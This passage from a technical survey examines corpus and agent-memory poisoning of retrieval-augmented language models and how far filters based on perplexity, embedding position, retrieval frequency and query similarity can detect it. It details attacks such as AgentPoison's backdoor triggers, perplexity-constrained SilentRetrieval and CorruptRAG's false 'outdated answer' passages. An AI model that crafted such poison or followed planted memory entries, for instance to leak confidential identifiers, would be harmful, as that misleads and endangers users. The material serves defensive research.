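Questions and documents tend to occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space, so a vector surrounded by questions may rarely appear in the results when the filter searches with documents. The Adversarial Hubness Detector could also miss such a vector, since its test queries in the published experiments came from stored items too. Adding real user queries should help if they resemble future ones.

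Li, Zhou and colleagues inserted these vectors directly and attached text to them afterward. This threat is realistic when an operator downloads a dataset with ready-made embeddings. If the operator recomputes the embeddings from the text, the poisoned vectors are removed, and the attacker again has to find text that produces a suitable embedding.

### Entries with one target or no history

Attackers who target one known question with each text, as Zou and colleagues did, do not need a hub. Suppose a defender scans a corpus of 5,000 entries with 10,000 queries and a k of 20, and such a text is retrieved only for its own question. It appears once if that question is among the queries and never otherwise, while the average entry appears 40 times. This rate is unusually low, but many clean texts are also rarely retrieved, so rejecting all such entries would remove a great deal of harmless text.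 *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, calls points that never appear among any other point's nearest neighbors antihubs, and reports that they become more common in normally distributed data as dimensions are added. Pathak and Sharma state that their filter is not meant to stop attacks on a single question.

A new entry has no retrieval history, so a filter that acts before storage has to simulate one. For each of its prepared queries, the filter by Pathak and Sharma stores the similarity of the entry currently in k-th place. A new document would enter the top-k if its own similarity is higher, so the filter can estimate the document's retrieval rate by comparing it with each stored value:

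$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[d\cdot q_j > \tau_j\right].$$

Here $d$ is the new document's embedding, $q_j$ is one of $M$ prepared queries, and $\tau_j$ is the stored similarity that the document must exceed to be retrieved for $q_j$. The sum counts the queries for which the document would be retrieved. If the document exceeds the stored similarity for 60 of 1,000 queries, its estimated retrieval rate is 6%.

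These comparisons, and keeping the stored values up to date, took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document. The estimate was less accurate when the filter had fewer queries. Its ranking of documents had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from a full scan when it used all the available queries, and 0.77 when it used about half. Neither correlation measures how well the estimate would match users' future questions.

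### Small memories

A hub's retrieval rate can't exceed the average by as much in a personal memory as in a large corpus. With 200 notes and a k of 5, the average rate is 5/200, or 2.5%, so even a note retrieved for every query is only 40 times the average. In a corpus of a million passages with the same k, the average is 0.0005%, and a passage retrieved for just 1% of queries is 2,000 times the average. A passage retrieved for 10% of queries would be an extreme hub in that corpus, but a note with the same rate is only four times the average in the memory.

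Chance also matters more when a user has asked few questions. After 100 queries, the average note in this memory will have appeared two or three times. Even if all 200 notes were equally likely to appear, about three would appear seven or more times by chance. Some legitimate notes should also appear often, such as one about the user's job or preferred language.

Retrieval frequency can still reveal poison in a small memory if the attack depends on the poison being retrieved for many kinds of query. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied three AI agents that wrote business reports using a shared memory with 90 background documents. The poison looked like company policy and led the agents to include confidential identifiers in their reports. Each agent searched the memory with a different type of query and received three documents. Scoring each entry by whether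 it was retrieved for several dissimilar types of query separated poisoned from clean entries with an AUROC of 1.0. A wording filter would probably miss this poison because it was fluent and looked legitimate.

The perfect score was partly due to the test's design, because Ahad and colleagues had selected poisoned entries that were retrieved across query types. When they narrowed entries to evade the filter, none both escaped detection and kept its full effect. But they acknowledge that an attacker could plant several entries, each aimed at one agent, to keep every entry's score low.

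An attacker may not need to write a new hub. Root (2026), in *Hub-based memory poisoning*, selected ordinary conversations that were already stored in an assistant's memory and lay close to its natural hubs. These conversations appeared for many unrelated queries and displaced more useful notes, which made the assistant's answers worse. A frequency filter might flag them, but it could not tell them from harmless notes that are just as central.

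## Passages optimized to remain fluent

Perplexity filters usually rely on public language models, so an attacker can compute the same score as the defender. The attacker can then search for passages that are similar to the target queries and also have low enough perplexity to pass the filter. The filter's effect on this attack depends on how much the perplexity constraint reduces retrieval success.

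A fluency constraint may only slightly reduce a poisoned passage's similarity to its target queries. Word order barely affects a text's embedding, so putting the words in a likely order should change the similarity little. The constraint also rules out rare tokens, but an attacker can often replace them with more common words of related meaning.

### AgentPoison: a trigger that has to read naturally

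Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison to attack agents that look up past examples before they act. Gowda later tested this trigger attack on memory notes. Each entry in such an agent's memory pairs an earlier request with the action taken. The attacker adds a few entries whose requests contain a trigger phrase. When a later request contains the same phrase, the agent should retrieve these entries and copy their action, while other requests work as usual. The attacker also needs a way to get the phrase into a request.

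The search looks for a good trigger $x$. Write $E(q \oplus x)$ for the embedding of a request $q$ with the trigger inserted, $\bar{E}$ for the average of these embeddings over a sample $Q$ of requests, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ for the centers of clusters of normal requests in the memory. Two terms describe where the triggered requests lie:

$$U = \frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus x)-c_n\|, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}\|.$$

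The uniqueness term rewards a large $U$, meaning triggered requests are far from normal ones. The compactness term rewards a small $C$, meaning triggered requests are close to each other. Suppose normal requests cluster at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two triggered requests land at (2, 5) and (2, 7). Then $U$ is about 6.3 and $C$ is 1. A poisoned entry at (2, 6) is one unit from each triggered request, while the normal clusters are more than five units from either, so the poisoned entry ranks first for both.

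Another term measures whether the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. The coherence term is the average surprisal of the triggered request under GPT-2, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Chen and colleagues set an upper limit on this term in their formulation, but their search instead gives more coherent candidates a better chance of selection. Because the average covers the whole request, the user's ordinary words dilute the trigger's effect on it.

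The researchers attacked a driving agent with 23,000 stored examples, a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and a health-records agent with 700 examples. They report an average retrieval success of 82% and an end-to-end success of 63%, with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. They count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned. Retrieval success ranged from 58% in one question-answering test to 100% in one health-records test. But the health-records agent had two poisoned entries among about 700, or 0.29%, which is above the reported limit of 0.1%.

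The end-to-end figure probably overstates the attack's effect. For the question-answering agent, any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as a success, and in one setting the agent answered 49% of questions incorrectly without an attack. BadChain, an older attack, had an end-to-end success rate of 45.1% there, even though it filled the search results with poison for only 1.2% of questions and never produced the intended reasoning. AgentPoison's 72.5% is higher, but much of it may consist of ordinary mistakes.

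### Queries, stored entries and empty regions

Chen and colleagues plot the perplexity of requests with and without the trigger, and the two distributions nearly coincide. The plot covers incoming requests, whereas a memory filter scores stored entries. The stored request also contains the trigger, so its perplexity should be similar, but the plot does not cover the rest of the entry. For the driving agent, the rest may look entirely normal, because the researchers took genuine records in which the correct action was to stop and added only the trigger, hoping the agent would associate the phrase with stopping.

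Despite the overlap, triggered requests can have high perplexity. They averaged 15 for the driving agent and 77 for the question-answering agent, but 505 for the health-records agent, whose trigger was two unrelated words. A limit of 200, which Kim and colleagues used for passages, would reject many of the health-records agent's triggered requests, along with any clean requests above that limit.

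With a perplexity filter on incoming requests, AgentPoison's end-to-end success against the driving agent was 47.2%, compared with 55% to 60% without the filter. Triggers optimized by GCG, the chatbot attack, had a success rate of only 4.6% with the filter. Chen and colleagues give no threshold with these results, so it is unclear how strict the filter was.

Moving poison into an empty region may replace one trace with another, since position filters look for isolated entries. The attack also depends heavily on this isolation. Without the uniqueness term, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent, from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent and from 98.9% to 65.6% for the health-records agent. Position filters did not reliably detect Gowda's version, which started near the center of the target queries and may have been less isolated.

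### Limits, rewards and by-products

AgentPoison optimizes a phrase in the query. In corpus poisoning the attacker usually has no control over the query, so the stored passage itself has to be both similar and fluent. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, starts from the clean passage that ranks first for the target question and changes several tokens at a time. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, the search maximizes

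$$\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(d)) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \mathrm{PPL}(d)-\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a perplexity limit and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A passage below the limit pays no penalty, so the attacker does not give up similarity to become more fluent than the filter requires. Qian set the limit at 50 because about 95% of clean passages from Natural Questions scored below 48.6, which is how a defender might choose a threshold. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage.

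With one poisoned passage per question and Contriever as the retriever, the passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries, and the system endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. The poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for clean passages. When a false sentence was added to the top-ranked passage without the token search, the passage was retrieved for only 38.2% of queries, so the search still improved retrieval substantially within the limit.

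The retrieval figures need some caution. The published rate is the same 84.6% whether the passage has no false sentence, one from a template or one written by the language model. That would be surprising if Qian measured all three on the finished passages, because adding a sentence changes the passage's embedding. The corpus was also small, at 361,000 passages, and Contriever is unusually easy to attack. In a test with 21 million passages, retrieval success was 74.2%.

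Collin Zhang, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov developed adversarial decoding, which Kim and colleagues tested under the name AdvDecoding. The method draws candidate tokens from a language model, so each candidate is already fairly probable. Qian classifies it as an attack on generation that isn't optimized for retrieval, but Kim and colleagues used it to get documents retrieved, often past a perplexity filter.

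An attack can also produce more probable passages without a perplexity term in its objective. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct a document from its token embeddings. To attack a document, they trained a small network to change those embeddings so that the reconstructed words differ but the document's overall vector stays almost the same. The goal is a useless document that ranks where the useful one did. Because the reconstruction model predicts each token from its context, its output is much more probable than HotFlip's.

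On six datasets, the new method's passages had an average perplexity of 159 to 522, compared with 6,033 to 59,469 for HotFlip's, measured with a Llama model instead of GPT-2. The new passages reached the top ten less often than HotFlip's on every dataset, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but reached the top 50 more often on four of the six. They still read as nonsense. Li, Lupart and colleagues show that their perplexity overlaps with that of clean documents on Quora, where the documents are questions averaging only 11 words. Short texts often have high perplexity anyway, so the overlap may not hold for longer documents.

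When Li, Lupart and colleagues tried passages made with this method on other retrievers, the passages also worked better than HotFlip's on most datasets. They suggest the lower perplexity may be the reason, but this is doubtful because the documents that transferred best were their baseline, in which they had replaced 30% of the tokens at random, and those had perplexities in the thousands. These documents kept most of the original words, so shared content seems a better explanation than fluency.

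In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write poison directly. Training rewards text that is similar to the question and changes a test system's answer, including when the question is reworded. It also rewards lower perplexity, and unlike Qian's penalty, this reward keeps growing even after perplexity falls below that of ordinary text. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, the resulting passages changed 88% of answers, compared with 54% for the next best attack.

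The evidence that Confundo's passages would pass a perplexity filter is much weaker. When discussing this defense, Hu and colleagues use only one example question to compare the attacks. Confundo's passage for that question has three short sentences that all give the same false answer. Repetition makes text easy for a language model to predict, so perplexity can be low even when a reader would find the passage odd.

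### What filters and readers still notice

Qian tested four detectors, one at a time, on passages from SilentRetrieval and three earlier attacks. The version of GASLITE in this comparison also takes fluency into account. The table shows the share of poisoned passages that each detector caught.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
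| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The perplexity filter would reject a little under 5% of clean Natural Questions passages, so catching 8.7% of the poison is not much better than chance. It caught some passages even though the attacker used the same limit, because Qian computed the defender's score with separate software that can process a passage slightly differently. Mahalanobis distance caught less of the gibberish than the perplexity filter but more of the fluent passages. It caught 31.6% of the fluent passages, which would be useful at a false-positive rate of 1% but nearly worthless at 30%, and the table gives no false-positive rates.

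Qian also asked ten people with experience in language research to rate how suspicious 600 documents seemed, 150 of each kind, without a filter's help. A document counted as flagged if its combined rating was at least 4 out of 5. The raters flagged 83.3% of the passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method, 56.7% with Zou and colleagues' method, 14.7% with SilentRetrieval, and 7.3% of the clean documents.

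Readers flagged 22 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). But with samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points. Readers also rated the poisoned passages less fluent, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for clean text. As a filter, these readers would have performed poorly for the expense, missing 85% of SilentRetrieval's passages and rejecting 7% of clean ones.

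In a smaller test, three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia judged whether passages would survive a first review. They thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would survive, compared with 34% and 12% for the two earlier attacks. The test included no clean passages for comparison.

An attack can also evade a perplexity filter without using fluent text. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) add about ten optimized tokens to an existing document so that retrievers stop returning it. This hides a document instead of promoting one, but the detection problem is the same. The added tokens are a jumble of programming terms and unrelated words, and they raised the perplexity of every document. But no edited document had higher perplexity than the highest-perplexity clean document in its corpus, and only 2.7% to 11.4% had higher perplexity than the clean document ranked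 100th.

Those corpora held 50,000 to 62,000 documents, so a threshold at 100th place corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. A filter set to reject 1% or 5% of clean documents would catch more, but Li, Cao and colleagues do not say how many. Their published example is a document of about 7,000 characters that ends with a short string of gibberish. A sliding window would have a better chance of catching that string. An operator who keeps earlier versions could also compare a document's perplexity before and after an edit. The comparison would show an increase in every case, but honest edits can raise perplexity too.

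### The measured cost

Comparing runs of the same attack under different constraints is the better way to measure how much fluency weakens it. A fluent attack and an unrelated gibberish attack differ in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fluency. For example, SilentRetrieval's passages were retrieved more often than the gibberish passages in Qian's tests, presumably because SilentRetrieval starts from a top-ranked passage and uses a better search method. Perplexities in the table are comparable only within the same attack and task.

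| Attack | Constraint | Perplexity | Retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | No coherence term | 36.6 | 83.5% |
| | Coherence term | 14.8 | 80.0% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | No coherence term | 81.8 | 67.7% |
| | Coherence term | 76.6 | 65.5% |
| AgentPoison, health records | No coherence term | 955.4 | 95.4% |
| | Coherence term | 505.0 | 98.9% |
| SilentRetrieval | Limit of 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% |
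| | Limit of 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% |
| | Limit of 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% |

The coherence term, which favors natural wording, lowered AgentPoison's retrieval success by at most 3.5 points and raised it by 3.5 points in the health-records test. Each test used between 100 and 250 requests, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Removing the uniqueness term, which favors an unusual embedding position, lowered retrieval success by 23 to 40 points.

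Tightening SilentRetrieval's perplexity limit from 80 to 50 weakened the attack by 3.3 points, and tightening it to 30 weakened it by 11.6. Qian did not report a run without a limit, so the full effect could be larger. A defender would have trouble exploiting this, though. Clean passages had an average perplexity of 28.4 with a standard deviation of 12.7, so a threshold of 30 would probably reject more than a third of them, and the attack would still reach the top ten for about three quarters of questions.

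Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE against a perplexity filter and a norm filter. They set each threshold at the highest value among clean passages, so neither filter produced false positives. The attacker inserted ten passages aimed at questions about one subject. Both filters worked well against the original attack, and they then adapted the attack to each filter.

Three variants of the attack were designed to evade the perplexity filter. One added a perplexity term to the objective, another restricted the search to tokens that GPT-2 considers likely, and the third used far fewer optimized tokens. All three kept most of the attack's success on E5, a retriever that uses cosine similarity. The third variant doesn't need to measure fluency, because a shorter string of gibberish raises a passage's average perplexity less.

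The norm filter was harder to evade. On the fine-tuned Contriever, a version of GASLITE with a penalty for long vectors reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries after filtering, although Contriever models were among the easiest to attack without a filter. Earlier attacks scored about 0% even without a filter. The penalty removes the advantage of long vectors, which makes these models so vulnerable, whereas requiring fluent text removes little that the attack needs. The two results come from different retrievers, so the losses in attack success are not directly comparable, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better search could improve the trade-off between limiting vector length and attack success.

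The zero-false-positive thresholds also favor the attacker. In a corpus of millions of passages, a single table or foreign-language passage can set the perplexity limit very high. A defender who accepted a false-positive rate of 1% would have a stricter filter, which might catch more of the adapted passages.

### Several filters at once

None of these studies requires an attacker to satisfy limits on wording, position and retrieval frequency at the same time. Ben-Tov and Sharif imposed their two filters separately. Chen and colleagues combined coherence with a position term, but that term pushes the poison away from clean entries, while passing a position filter would require keeping it close to them.

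Qian recommends layers of defenses but tested the four detectors individually. Together, they could catch anywhere from 34% of SilentRetrieval passages, if the best detector already catches everything the others do, to 89%, if no two detectors catch the same passage. Their false positives would also add up to some extent.

The closest test of multiple constraints combines a perplexity limit with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and re-sorts the results. The reranker reduced SilentRetrieval's top-ten rate from 84.6% to 73.2%. When Qian added the reranker's score to the attack's objective and kept the perplexity limit, the rate rose to 79.4%, recovering about half of the loss. Average perplexity rose only from 32.4 to 34.8.

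Qian then added a word-matching search, so the attacker had to satisfy three ranking methods as well as the perplexity limit. This defense lowered the top-ten rate to 67.3%, and adapting the attack raised it to 71.6%, recovering only a quarter of the loss. Additional constraints therefore seem to make adaptation harder. But rerankers and word matching measure relevance, which the attacker wants anyway, so limits on position or retrieval frequency could have a different effect.

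## Poison written as ordinary prose

An attacker can also skip the token search and have a language model write the passage. Language models mostly generate likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity even without a fluency constraint.

### A false statement on the right subject

In the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever, GPT-4 writes a short paragraph supporting the false answer, and the attacker adds text resembling the question to help the retriever find it. Zou and colleagues tested each paragraph by checking that a language model given only that paragraph produced the false answer. GPT-4 averaged 1.2 to 2.7 attempts per passage, depending on the dataset. With five passages per question, this version changed 97% of answers on Natural Questions.

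The attack does not require a strong model to write the poison. When Llama 2 with seven billion parameters wrote the paragraphs, the attack still changed 92% of answers on Natural Questions and 79% on MS MARCO. Self-RAG and CRAG, which check whether retrieved texts are relevant, still gave the false answer to 77% and 78% of the Natural Questions targets, presumably because the poison was relevant.

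Not all malicious prose is this easy to retrieve. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested unoptimized malicious texts on 11 standard collections and found that natural queries never retrieved them. They add that repeating the question in the text helps only modestly. Their results probably differ from PoisonedRAG's because a false answer shares the question's subject, while the arbitrary instructions they want to plant, such as a command to send out a user's private keys, have little in common with it. Their own attack adds a short string of optimized tokens, which a wording filter could detect.

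### One passage instead of five

Five poisoned passages can fill the top five results and leave no room for true ones, but a single poisoned passage has to compete with true passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack designed for the single-passage case. Its passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer information, which makes true passages in the same results look outdated.

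One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the template's text as a more natural statement. The table shows the share of answers changed with one passage per question, five retrieved texts and GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 97% | 98% | 92% |
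| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The retriever returned both PoisonedRAG's passages and the rewritten ones at least 97% of the time, so the gain comes from a more persuasive payload. Retrieving 30 texts instead of 5 barely reduced CorruptRAG's success.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a perplexity filter. A defender who finds one passage built from the fixed template can search for the same sentences elsewhere, but the rewritten version is harder to find this way. An attack that uses a single passage also has no near-copies around it in the embedding space that could reveal it.

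They tested a language model as a detector. On Natural Questions, it caught 95% of passages that contained an explicit instruction to the answering model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages, at a false-positive rate of 20%, which is worse than random flagging. The two false-positive rates are hard to reconcile, because the attack should hardly affect how a detector treats clean text. Still, the detector seems to have recognized commands, and CorruptRAG's passages only make claims.

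### Documents for unknown questions

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG assume that the attacker knows the target question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its attack starts from a genuine document and changes one or more of its facts. A language model predicts what different kinds of readers might ask about the document and works those interests into the text. It then revises the text using feedback from a substitute retriever and a substitute answering model, because the attacker has no access to the real ones.

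Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections. Each trial used one poisoned document and tested it on a real question that the attack had not used. Their published success rates cover only the trials in which the poisoned document was retrieved, so multiplying them by the retrieval rate gives the share of all questions for which the attack changed the answer. The table covers attacks on a single fact. PoisonedRAG had to use guessed questions in this comparison too.

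| Collection | MIRAGE: retrieved in the top five | MIRAGE: answer changed if retrieved | MIRAGE: all questions | PoisonedRAG: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| FinQA (financial) | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| TiEBe (news events) | 100.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |

Chen and colleagues also used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare the logarithm of perplexity on the biomedical collection. Text made with GCG, the gradient-based chatbot attack, had a median near 5. MIRAGE's documents and clean documents both had medians of about 1, and their distributions overlapped. These medians correspond to perplexities of about 148 and 2.7 if the logarithms are natural, or about 100,000 and 10 if they are base 10.

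GCG is a weak baseline here because the retriever never returned its texts on this collection, so filtering them out prevents no harm. Chen and colleagues also give no AUROC or false-positive rate for the comparison, so it does not show how much of MIRAGE's poison a given threshold would miss.

A detector based on GPT-4o mini caught 86.4% of the passages made with Zhong and colleagues' gradient method, but only 2.6% of MIRAGE's documents and 1.1% of PoisonedRAG's. Chen and colleagues liken its performance on MIRAGE to random guessing. But the detector flagged no clean documents, so its standard for flagging was extremely strict. A looser standard might catch more poison but also flag some clean documents.

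Rewording does little to remove such poison. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the retrieved documents, MIRAGE's success among them fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

### A perplexity filter against optimized text and prose

Zou and colleagues reported that perplexity could not separate PoisonedRAG's passages from clean text without a high false-positive rate. Their test is hard to interpret because the only scoring model they name, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens but does not assign them probabilities, so it cannot compute perplexity by itself.

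Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran a clearer test in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). They scored 1,000 random texts from each corpus with Llama 2 and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which should reject about 10% of such texts. For each attack and dataset, they chose 50 questions on which the attack had already succeeded. The success rate without a filter was therefore 100%, and the last column shows the rate with the filter on. "Prose" is the PoisonedRAG version without access to the retriever, and "optimized" is the version that uses the retriever's gradients.

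| Dataset | PoisonedRAG version | Poison missed | Clean texts rejected | Answers still changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Prose | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| | Optimized | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Prose | 45.6% | 18.1% | 64% |
| | Optimized | 0% | 79.7% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | Prose | 56.4% | 8.3% | 62% |
| | Optimized | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |

On Natural Questions, the filter removed no passages. The threshold was evidently so high that even optimized passages scored below it, although Kim and colleagues removed nearly all such passages with a fixed perplexity limit. Random passages from a corpus may include tables, lists and fragments, which would raise the 90th-percentile threshold. The clean passages retrieved for questions all scored below it, so they were probably better-formed prose. Calibrating on retrieved passages might have given a more useful threshold.

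The other two datasets show the advantage of ordinary prose more directly, since the filter caught every optimized passage but missed about half of those written as prose. The share of clean text the filter also rejected is uncertain. The same threshold on the same corpus should reject similar shares in both tests, but the rates on HotpotQA were 18.1% and 79.7%.

A second threshold, set above the scores of all 1,000 sample texts, left the prose attack at 100% on every dataset. An operator who chose this threshold to avoid almost all false positives would therefore have had no protection against the attack.

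### Poison that is more predictable than clean text

An attacker may want the model to give a useless answer instead of a false one. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this a soft failure. The answer is fluent and on topic but avoids any conclusion, for instance by describing the sources as contradictory. Their attack, DEJA, has a language model write a document and revise it until the document leads to answers that are vague enough. With one document per question and the GTR-base retriever, the attack caused soft failures in 80% to 98% of cases across three datasets and three answering models.

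DEJA's objective has no perplexity term, but Zhang and colleagues found that its documents were on average at least as predictable as clean ones. For each dataset, they used Llama 2 to compute the perplexity of 236 to 275 poisoned documents and 477 to 495 clean passages.

| Dataset | Clean text: average perplexity | Poison: average perplexity | AUROC of high perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
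| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The averages for Natural Questions are misleading. Clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few had extremely high scores. If 14 of the 495 passages scored around 600 and the rest about 12, the mean and standard deviation would be much the same. The AUROC, which is not affected by how extreme these scores are, was 0.548, close to chance. On this dataset, perplexity was almost useless for separating poison from clean text, and the poison was not generally more fluent.

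On HotpotQA, the averages are nearly equal but the AUROC is 0.760, so high perplexity was somewhat informative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would still reject many legitimate documents.

On FiQA, the financial collection, clean text had higher perplexity than the poison in about 80% of pairs, contrary to the usual assumption. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would mostly remove clean documents.

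### Rejecting text that is too predictable

A defender could instead reject text with unusually low perplexity. On FiQA, this reverses the ranking and raises the AUROC from 0.197 to 0.803. It makes detection worse on the other two datasets, lowering the AUROC to 0.452 on Natural Questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA. The defender would have to know in advance whether to reject low or high perplexity for a given corpus and attack.

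Even on FiQA, where DEJA's documents have similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 1.9, a limit near their average of 11.4 would catch only about half of them. It would also reject roughly a fifth of clean documents, because a clean document scores below a poisoned one about that often.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such a filter would penalize the most reliable legitimate passages, though they did not measure reliability. Definitions, legal notices and standard product descriptions would be at risk because they use conventional wording. Famous passages may score very low because the scoring model saw them in training, and repetitive text can also score as fluent. The filter could also penalize people who write in a second language, who may rely on common words and simple sentences, and the many people who now draft or edit their texts with a language model.

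The problem is worse in an assistant's memory, where the assistant's own model often writes the notes. Predictable wording is normal there, so a filter that rejects it would remove much of the memory. The filter also would not distinguish legitimate notes from poison that the assistant writes itself, as in MINJA.

### The most that a threshold can catch

The overlap between clean and poisoned scores sets a general limit on detection. Let $P$ be the distribution of a filter's scores for clean entries and $Q$ the distribution for poisoned ones. The filter rejects an entry if its score falls in some set $A$, such as all scores above a threshold. The false-positive rate is then $P(A)$ and the detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference that any such set can produce:

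$$d = \sup_A |Q(A)-P(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It follows directly that

$$Q(A) - P(A) \le d.$$

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter can catch at most 11% of the poison. In a store of 1,000 clean entries and 10 poisoned ones, it would reject about ten clean entries and catch, on average, about one of the poisoned ones. Changing the threshold cannot avoid this limit.

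Most filters will do worse than the limit allows. Suppose perplexity is low for 20% of clean entries, medium for 60% and high for 20%, while the shares for poisoned entries are 25%, 65% and 10%. The distance is 0.1, but the filter achieves a gap that large between the shares of poisoned and clean entries it rejects only if it rejects everything with low or medium perplexity, which is 90% of the poison and 80% of the clean text. A defender who can reject only 1% of clean entries does best by rejecting some of the low-perplexity entries at random, which catches only 1.25% of the poison. To get close to the limit of 11%, about a tenth of the poisoned entries would need scores that clean entries almost never have.

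The distance also limits the AUROC, which is the area under a curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. At each false-positive rate $x$, the curve can be no higher than $x+d$, and it can never exceed 1. The area under that boundary gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

For a distance of 0.1, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.595. By the same formula, the AUROC of 0.760 for DEJA on HotpotQA implies a distance of at least 0.31 in that sample, so perplexity carries some information about the attack there.

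However, an AUROC near 0.5 does not imply a small distance. If half of the clean entries scored 5, the other half scored 20 and all the poison scored 12, the AUROC would be 0.5 but the distance would be 1. A filter that rejected only scores near 12 would make no errors. This could also be true, to a lesser degree, for DEJA on Natural Questions, where the poison scores had a standard deviation of only 2.1. To choose which range of scores to reject, a defender would need examples of the attack, and the attacker could avoid that range by changing the writing style.

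The limit applies to the score a filter uses. Adding a second measurement, such as embedding position, can increase the distance between clean and poisoned entries but cannot reduce it, because the filter can ignore the new measurement. The attacker then has to match clean text on both measurements.

### Falsehood is not a wording statistic

A false statement can have exactly the same style as a true one. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday" will have similar perplexities, and nothing in the wording shows which is correct. Perplexity also can't distinguish a deliberate lie from an honest mistake with the same wording.

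A language model may assign a lower probability to a false statement if it has learned the relevant fact, but this is a weak signal in a whole passage. Suppose replacing the true answer with a false one raises the surprisal of one token from 0.1 to 8 nats in a passage of 100 tokens. The average surprisal rises by 0.079 nats and the perplexity by about 8%. The clean Natural Questions passages in Qian's tests had an average perplexity of 28.4, so an 8% rise would add about 2.3, less than a fifth of their standard deviation. The signal disappears for facts missing from the scoring model's training data, including most of what a company or a user would store. A surprising true statement can also have a higher perplexity than a plausible false one.

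Checking what a text claims can work much better than scoring its wording. RAGForensics, the main method in Zhang and colleagues' traceback study, starts when a user reports a wrong answer. A language model then checks whether each retrieved text leads to that answer. Across three attacks and three datasets, the method missed at most 3.2% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. Removing the texts it identified reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to zero on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and to between 6% and 12% on HotpotQA.

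But this method works only if someone notices the error, and a user who receives one of DEJA's vague answers may assume that the corpus has no better information. It also relies on honest reports. The judging model is told to ignore whether the reported answer is true, so a false complaint about a correct answer could make the system remove the passages that support it.

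## Comparing a new memory with the queries users ask

Poison has to be close to the queries it targets, even if it is fluent, so a filter can reject entries that match users' queries too closely. RAGuard includes such a test at query time. MEMSAD, the memory filter that Gowda published in May 2026, applies the same idea before an entry is stored, using recent queries in place of future ones.

### Scoring a note against recent queries

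MEMSAD keeps a list of recent queries, $q_1$ to $q_m$, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. It embeds the candidate note $c$, computes its cosine similarity to each query, and averages the highest similarity and the mean similarity:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{2}\max_i \cos(E(c),E(q_i)) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(E(c),E(q_i)).$$

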